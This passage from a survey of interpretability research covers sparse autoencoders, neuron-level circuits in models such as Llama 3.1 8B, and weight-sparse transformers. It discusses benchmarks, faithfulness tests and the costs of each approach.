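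The evidence from steering, which means changing a latent's value to influence what the model writes, is similar. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited AxBench, a benchmark on which autoencoders had done worse than simple methods. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts instead of using labels written by a language model. On several topics, steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still worked less well than prompting the model. High sparsity made little difference. Some of the improvement may have come from the simpler labels, which also helped prompting, and from choosing the steering strength separately for each latent. Even so, poor labels seem to explain part of the earlier failure.

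### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there reported a test of whether autoencoders helped with a task people already wanted to do: detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's refusals. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

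The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. It was nearly perfect even on the new data. Probes using five or more autoencoder latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but transferred less well. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers had expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalise better than the baseline, because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

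Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that latents sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of other methods gave no consistent improvement. In their summary of the work, they also warn that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on practical tasks.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders. They cited other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering and known problems such as absorption, as well as the probing result, which they did not consider sufficient reason on its own. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, and thought Matryoshka autoencoders had made substantial progress on absorption. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described the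 team's wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods it could test on practical tasks.

### Discovery, auditing and circuit tracing

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the probing test was a poor way to judge autoencoders, because even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse probe generalise better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a clear gap still suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

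This is partly a disagreement about what autoencoders are for. If researchers already know which concept they want and have labelled examples of it, a linear probe is hard to beat. The case for autoencoders is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, or can't collect data that isolates the concept. Smith and colleagues' own autoencoders revealed formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples that a probe could have exploited. Marks's main example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and partly relies on gender. People can pick out the latents related to gender and switch them off without any data labelled by gender.

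Marks acknowledges that these successes are less impressive next to simple alternatives. Deleting gendered words also worked well on the biographies. In an auditing game, where researchers look for a hidden problem in a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Marks concludes that autoencoders are useful as a fancy form of clustering, loosely connected to the model's mechanisms, and that people who hoped for a complete and accurate account are right to be disappointed.

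Circuit tracing goes further by testing how features affect one another and the output. It often uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feedforward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later feedforward layers. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software for circuit tracing on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

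The software holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed for one prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and tokens, so the software can calculate each contribution exactly. Users remove the weak connections from the resulting graph, propose an explanation of what remains, and change particular features to see whether the output changes as predicted. Hanna and colleagues note that many active features don't matter for the output. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, and it can miss important mechanisms if much of the effect passes through parts of the activations that the transcoders fail to reconstruct.

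Researchers can also test autoencoder latents without introducing reconstruction error. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026) subtracts only the chosen latents' contributions from the model's original activations, which keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. If the model's behaviour changes, the removed directions matter to it. This doesn't show that those directions are the model's own units, because Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random dictionaries did as well as trained ones at causal editing. Sparsity helps researchers find readable candidate features, but a readable latent may have little effect on the output, and one that has an effect may still mix several of the model's features.

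## Are the neurons of ordinary language models sparse enough to read directly?

A sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained, and its latents may not be units that the model uses. The model's own neurons have neither problem, but most researchers gave up on reading them because so many seemed polysemantic. In 2026, several groups argued that this was a mistake. They have good evidence that a small share of a model's neurons accounts for most of its computation on any one token, but in a large model that share can still be hundreds of thousands of neurons.

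### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. They built sentences from four templates, with openings such as "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", and measured how strongly the model favoured the right verb over the wrong one. They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each neuron's effect on this preference. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, set the rest to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

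A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful. It was also nearly complete, because ablating only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. The model has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), so 200 is less than 0.05% of them. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the researchers count a neuron separately at each token position.

Earlier studies had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured the feedforward layer's output, after the down-projection. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before the down-projection, they found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because neurons form a "privileged basis", meaning the architecture gives each coordinate its own role. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so one can be off while its neighbour is on. The down-projection then mixes all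 the neurons' values.

Suppose a single neuron encodes whether the subject is plural. Before the down-projection, the circuit has to include only that neuron. The down-projection then spreads the information over as many as 4,096 entries of the layer's output, and keeping the ten largest would preserve only a small part of it. Consistent with this explanation, the estimated effects varied more among neurons than among the layer's outputs, with more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for most of the total.

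The researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long, so the usual method is to use gradients, which show how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. Gradients can be misleading for larger changes. A common remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two activations, such as those for the singular and plural versions of a sentence. In this study it took ten backward passes through the model, and it can be noisy in deep networks.

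Arora and colleagues used RelP, a method that needs one backward pass. It holds the attention pattern, the normalisation and the activation function's scaling fixed at their values for the current input. The rest of the computation is then linear, except where the layer multiplies the gate by the up-projection. If the gate is 2 and the up-projection is 3, the neuron's value is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6.

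When the researchers chose neurons with Integrated Gradients, the circuits still had to be somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder latents. Choosing the neurons with RelP closed this gap. RelP affected only this choice, because the researchers tested every circuit on the unmodified model. Neurons also came close to latents in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The method can also find intermediate steps in reasoning. When the researchers asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects. They picked out 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron made the model name the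 state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that individual neurons can have a clear role, but the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem, since reaching 80% faithfulness on the verb task took about 100,000 of the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons.

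### Goodfire's case that neurons are already clean

In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The sign matters because a neuron in a SwiGLU layer multiplies two numbers, either of which can be negative:

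| Input to the gate | Up-projection | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | −4 | −11.4 |
| −1 | 4 | −1.1 |
| −1 | −4 | 1.1 |

When the gate's input is clearly positive, the neuron can take a large positive or negative value, which adds its column of the down-projection matrix to the residual stream or subtracts it. Adding and subtracting can serve quite different functions, so it makes sense to examine each sign separately. But a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, then counts as two clean poles.

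Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to both "iy" and "do it yourself" by chance.

As Cammarata says, the 90% figure is rough, and it depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Weak activations were also the problem with Anthropic's softmax linear units. Goodfire responds that weak activations have little effect on the model.

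Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how sparse the neurons could be made in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If it had started at 2, perplexity would have risen from about 7.4 to 7.8. That is a small increase for removing so many activations, although the average loss on ordinary text can change little even when a particular ability is damaged more seriously.

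Reasoning seems to have been one such ability, since Tigges and colleagues report restoring it with what they call double-negative activations. These presumably occur when the gate's input and the up-projection are both negative, which gives a small positive value like the 1.1 in the table. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations would usually discard them.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) provides separate evidence that this negative range matters. Setting only the negative inputs to the activation function to zero in a small set of neurons made the model much worse at grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside this set left its grammar mostly intact. A weak activation can therefore be important for one task even if weak activations as a whole barely affect the average loss.

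### Do the descriptions predict when neurons fire?

A convincing description of a neuron may still be wrong. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they then tested in three ways.

- *Detection.* A language model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
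- *Simulation.* A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, for text where the neuron was strongly active. The predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
- *Writing.* A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

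The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because most neurons are rarely strongly active. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge makes mistakes about 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 50 by mistake and at most one correctly.

The other two tests are harder. Simulation tests how well the description predicts the strength of the neuron's firing, and measures whether errors matter to the model. The writing test is hard to pass by luck, but it shows only that the description identifies something that activates the neuron, which could still respond to other things. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes.

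Rare roles are the main reason to worry about the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend heavily on the prompts and documents it used. Interpretability is partly meant to predict how a model will behave in untested situations, so explaining its response to familiar text is not enough. The post suggests testing with gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, "glitch" tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

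The post has no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that neurons are any less readable on such text. The gap matters because a neuron could have a second role that appears only in jailbreaks. The texts that activate the neuron most strongly might never reveal this role, and removing that role would barely change the average loss. The same concern applies to Transluce's circuits, which come from four sentence templates and a handful of case studies.

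### What a neuron contributes to the output

So far, "polysemantic" has meant that a neuron *responds* to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows programme, look instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

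A neuron always contributes the same vector, and only the vector's sign and size vary. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

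Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts.

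The 1% figure counts sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. It also depends on a lens that can miss things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey note that noise from some token positions corrupts the lens's average, a problem they try to fix in a newer version.

Some evidence also suggests that a neuron isn't always the smallest readable unit. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed ROTATE, a method that separates an individual neuron's weights into several directions, each associated with a coherent set of words, and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. Both findings could be right if a neuron's weights contain several directions but usually only one matters at a time.

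Whether the "John" neuron counts as clean depends on what a reader wants to know. Its output helps explain why the model wrote "John". But someone monitoring a model for hacking would want to know whether the neuron fired because of the password cracker or the Gospel, and the output is the same in both cases. They would have to trace the circuit back to earlier neurons to find out.

If neurons are mostly clean, the overlapping directions predicted by the superposition hypothesis may be elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that they are in the residual stream, which needs much more compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors states this as a belief, based partly on toy models, but it fits the Transluce results. All 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write to a residual stream with only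 4,096 entries, so their output vectors have to overlap even if the neurons have separate roles.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, rather than fixing that number in advance.

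In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The third column below compares the models' parameter counts.

| Family | Model sizes | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
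| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons needed rises even as the share falls, because the total grows so quickly. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs 0.57 times the share, so it needs about 20.5 times as many neurons. For the number to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1%.

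The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so larger models are not proportionally harder to read. Factors other than size also matter, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Part of the rise may also come from the test itself, which is somewhat stricter for larger models. They usually start with a lower loss, so the 2.9% increase that the test allows is smaller in absolute terms. For example, it is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. This difference seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise.

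inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues had left its shared expert untouched and out of the percentage. Once that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%. This is what one would expect if the shared expert has 512 neurons, because the model then keeps 832 out of 4,608. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could also go, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss. The model is still quite sparse by this measure, but it needs about half as many neurons again as the original percentage suggests.

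### Does the router make neurons look selective?

The expert neurons Goodfire measured look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) provide some independent evidence that experts have clearer neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they found expert neurons less polysemantic than those in dense models, especially when the router used a smaller share of the experts.

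But the router determines which tokens an expert receives. If it sends an expert only punctuation marks, every neuron in that expert will appear to specialise in punctuation, even one that responds more or less at random. Selectivity measured on those tokens may therefore come from the router's sorting rather than from the neurons.

inneratom-ai checked this in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for putting similar vectors together, instead of with the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective. They looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In these two models, much of the apparent cleanness seems to come from sorting the tokens. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

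Even if the router does most of the sorting of tokens, the descriptions of the neurons can still be accurate. A neuron that receives only punctuation fires only on punctuation when the model runs. But its description leaves out much of the explanation, because it doesn't cover why the router sent the token to that expert.

### Which number matters for reading circuits?

The share of neurons needed matters for efficiency because it determines how much computation one could skip. The number of neurons matters more for following a circuit, since each one has to be understood and the number of possible connections grows even faster. There are about 98 million pairs among 14,000 neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000. Many of these pairs have no direct connection, but a person could not check even a small fraction of the rest.

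Automated descriptions help with part of this, because an agent has to describe each neuron only once and people can reuse the description on every token where that neuron fires. People still have to work out how the active neurons combined to produce a particular output.

However, 286,000 is not the size of a typical circuit, because the loss covers everything that helps predict the next token, including grammar, topic, style and factual knowledge. The 200 neurons in the Transluce circuit had to preserve only a preference between two verb forms. The two tests also treat the removed neurons differently. Arora and colleagues set them to their averages, which preserves any effect that is the same for every sentence. Goodfire and inneratom-ai set them to zero, so a neuron with a large but constant activation has to be kept, even though a reader can learn nothing about the current token from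 it.

The 286,000 figure is therefore probably higher than the number one would have to read to explain a single behaviour, and 200 is far too low for a full account of the model's prediction. It would be more useful to compare how many neurons the same behaviour needs, at the same faithfulness, in models of different sizes. If verb agreement took 200 neurons in a small model and 4,000 in a large one, reading circuits directly would become much harder as models grew. If it took about 200 in both, the rise that inneratom-ai found would mostly reflect larger models doing more things at once.

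Some practical tasks need only a few well-chosen neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much like the autoencoder latents that Google DeepMind tested. The selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These uses require neither extra training nor a complete circuit, but searching for one known kind of neuron can easily miss others that affect the same behaviour.

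## Do models trained with few nonzero weights have understandable circuits?

Even when single neurons have clear roles, there can be too many connections between them to follow, as in Arora and colleagues' verb circuit. Weight-sparse training removes most of the connections before anyone tries to interpret the model. This gives much smaller circuits on simple tasks, but it is less clear that those circuits match what the full model computes, and the models take a great deal of compute to train and run.

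### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues start with a dense transformer similar to GPT-2 and make it sparse during training. The share of weights they keep after each update falls steadily and reaches its final level halfway through training. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, so fewer neurons go dead. They also make activations mildly sparse wherever a layer reads, computes or writes a vector.

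Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, and they process at most 256 tokens at a time. The training data is Python code generated by GPT-4 models, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive. One part of each model stays dense, a table that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens based only on the current token. This table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

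### Finding the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to choose whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable, based on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. With the model's weights frozen, an optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise

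task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. An on-or-off switch has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The researchers keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, measured by the average number of edges, than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

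Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions. For example, going from 10,000 to 20,000 neurons with a million nonzero weights reduces the average per neuron from 100 to 50. The wider model also has many more places to put those weights, so training can choose from more wiring patterns. More training data improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

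### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for matching these quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

It relies on one attention head, which computes a query from the current token and a key from each token it can look back at. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position.

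To close the string in `print("hello`, the model has to find the opening quote, store its type and predict a quote of the same type.

1. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer read the token containing the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and mostly ignores the tokens in between.
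3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies a positive number for a double quote and a negative number for a single one.
4. That number raises the score of the matching closing quote.

This circuit implements an algorithm, and there is a reason for each connection. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the edges, without knowing the task in advance. But they found that only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across all the training data.

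Researchers chose three tasks because they looked simple, and worked out the circuits by hand. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing unnecessary nodes that the automatic search had left in. The circuit for telling whether a variable is a set or a string was harder, and they could explain it only partly. In that circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, and a later head uses the name to find that token.

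### Predicting a failure from the circuit

In the bracket-counting task, the model must predict whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". One attention channel is active at every opening bracket, and a head averages this channel over all the tokens so far. This average is the measure of nesting depth described in an earlier section. A second head then applies a threshold, and the model predicts "]]" if the average is high enough.

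An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so the circuit should fail in predictable ways. In this simplified example, each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.08.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
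| Nested list with a longer row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ] |

Both failures occurred in the full model, not just in the extracted circuit. Gao and colleagues could make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment, and the model stopped predicting "]]" when nested lists became long. This is better evidence than a small circuit with a low loss, because they never used these inputs to find the circuit.

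Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar mechanism, but a model can fail on long lists without having this exact circuit. The sparse model's errors tracked the activation that holds the average, which is more specific evidence for the circuit.

The published diagram is also simpler than the model. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the diagram omits have another 1,217. The researchers think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

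### Do the extracted circuits match the model?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work using small two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for choosing "he" or "she" after a name, and for a similar task with two names. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

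Drori then tested whether the extracted circuits did the same thing as the models they came from, and often they did not.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "when" after a sentence with a female name, such as "when rita went to the woods", and "is" after one with a male name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder. But the model had never learned the nonsense task, so finding a small circuit with a low loss doesn't show that the model contains the circuit's mechanism.

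In one pronoun circuit, the original attention head attended mainly to the earlier name. The extracted circuit had no query or key nodes, so its head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes were almost inactive except on names. A reader of this circuit would learn which information moved but would be misled about how the original model found it.

Some nodes also had a different meaning in a circuit than in the full model. In a circuit for the question-mark task, one node's activation was negative on questions and close to zero elsewhere, but in the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question.

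The fourth test shows most clearly why this matters. Drori used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because it refers to the first person, Leo. In every prompt used to find the circuit, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such prompts, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the second method and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

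Drori concludes that the results show a flaw in the method for extracting circuits, but are little evidence about whether sparse training itself is a good idea. It is unclear how far the results apply to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros instead of their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits in most of Drori's experiments, though one commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

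Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Suppose the kept nodes add 1 to the direction for the right answer, and the full model's vector has a length of 10. Normalisation scales the vector to length 1, which reduces their contribution to 0.1. If pruning first shrinks the vector to length 2, the same nodes contribute 0.5 after scaling. Drori prevented this by keeping the full model's scaling factors, and the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

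### A stricter test of what was left out

Another reason is that the search can delete one of two nodes that normally cancel each other. Suppose node A raises the score of "when" by 5 and node B lowers it by 5, so together they have no effect. A circuit that keeps A and deletes B will predict "when", although the full model does not.

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, proposed a way to catch this. If B is unimportant, restoring it should make no difference. In this example, restoring B removes the prediction, which shows that the circuit is false. The same test can be run by restoring random subsets of the deleted nodes, or by using an optimiser to search for the subset that does the most damage. The search needs limits, because it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's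 group requires the search to use one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into their method. Any set of components that includes the important ones should reproduce the model's output, whichever others are present. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. In the post announcing the paper, they say the adversarial search seemed important for finding the components that really mattered, which casts doubt on most other ways of extracting circuits. They are promoting a competing method, but the cancellation problem exists whichever method one prefers.

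The commenter also suspected, without having checked, that the recent work on reading neurons has the same problem. It may be less serious there because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects instead of searching directly for the set with the lowest loss, and Drori expects ranking to produce more faithful circuits.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests. One such test replaces an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes in the training data, not just its average, and this was much harder for their early circuits to pass. Their best defence is that they also ablated the circuits and predicted failures in the full model. A circuit unrelated to the model's real mechanism would probably not have predicted the errors on brackets.

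### Explaining one weight at a time

Studying individual weights instead of circuits also avoids the extraction problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters across text like the model's training data. They sampled nonzero weights from the feedforward layers, set each to zero, and found where the model's predictions changed most. Given those places, a language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to predict them, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

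To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only on the tokens where the function predicts it matters. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it on those tokens lowers the loss to 2.3401, the function has recovered 90% of the effect. They also test restoring the weight only on the remaining tokens. The function passes if the predicted tokens recover at least 75% of the effect, the remaining tokens recover at most 25%, and the predicted tokens make up no more than half of all tokens.

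The strictest measure counts a weight only if its explanation works reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the explanation | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

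The comparison between Drori's models is the most useful because both were trained on the same stories. The share of nonzero weights that could be reliably explained was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The gap remained when the researchers compared weights with similar effects on the loss. These results support sparse training and don't depend on the search that Drori criticised.

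Still, 15% means most of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The share that can be explained could be higher, because the functions can only check nearby tokens and can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Changing the language model that writes the functions also moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models kept the same ranking.

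The explanations also describe when a weight matters but not what it does. For one neuron that fires on numbers, the method produced separate explanations for nine incoming weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone looking only at the neuron would see a digit detector and miss this structure. But a full account would also need to explain how the neuron combines these signals and what the rest of the model does with the result.

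### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this overhead comes from hardware, which handles scattered zeros inefficiently. The training method is also inefficient, since many neurons still go dead and the model must stay partly dense for much of its training. The researchers expect improvements but don't think such models will ever be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

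They also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes the scale and the cost as unsolved problems.

Larger sparse models might not have readable circuits. On the harder tasks, the existing circuits still spread some concepts over several nodes, which also have other functions. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model even when its weights are sparse, or that their models are too narrow to avoid it. They also accept that a complex behaviour in a more capable model would have an extremely large circuit at this level of detail, and that some behaviours may have no simple description.

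Gao and colleagues mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and use it to learn what to look for in larger dense models. That depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak evidence of similar mechanisms, though, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

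### Bridges to dense models

Bridges are an attempt to use sparse models to explain an existing dense model. The researchers train a sparse model alongside a set of translators, one before each attention layer and each feedforward layer. Each translator has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

Training penalises inaccurate translation between the dense and sparse models' activations. It also penalises any difference from the dense model's usual output when the first few layers run in one model and the translated activations go through the remaining layers of the other. Without this second penalty, the sparse model could produce similar activations but use them in a different way.

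Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. They found the entry in the sparse model that recorded the type of quote, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they shifted the model's representation of the line "return True" toward that of "while True", and the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

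The translated directions affect the dense model in the expected way, but this doesn't show that the dense model has the same small circuit, because a direction can change a model's output without being one of the model's own units. The researchers call the work preliminary. They could train a bridged model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than covering everything a large model does.

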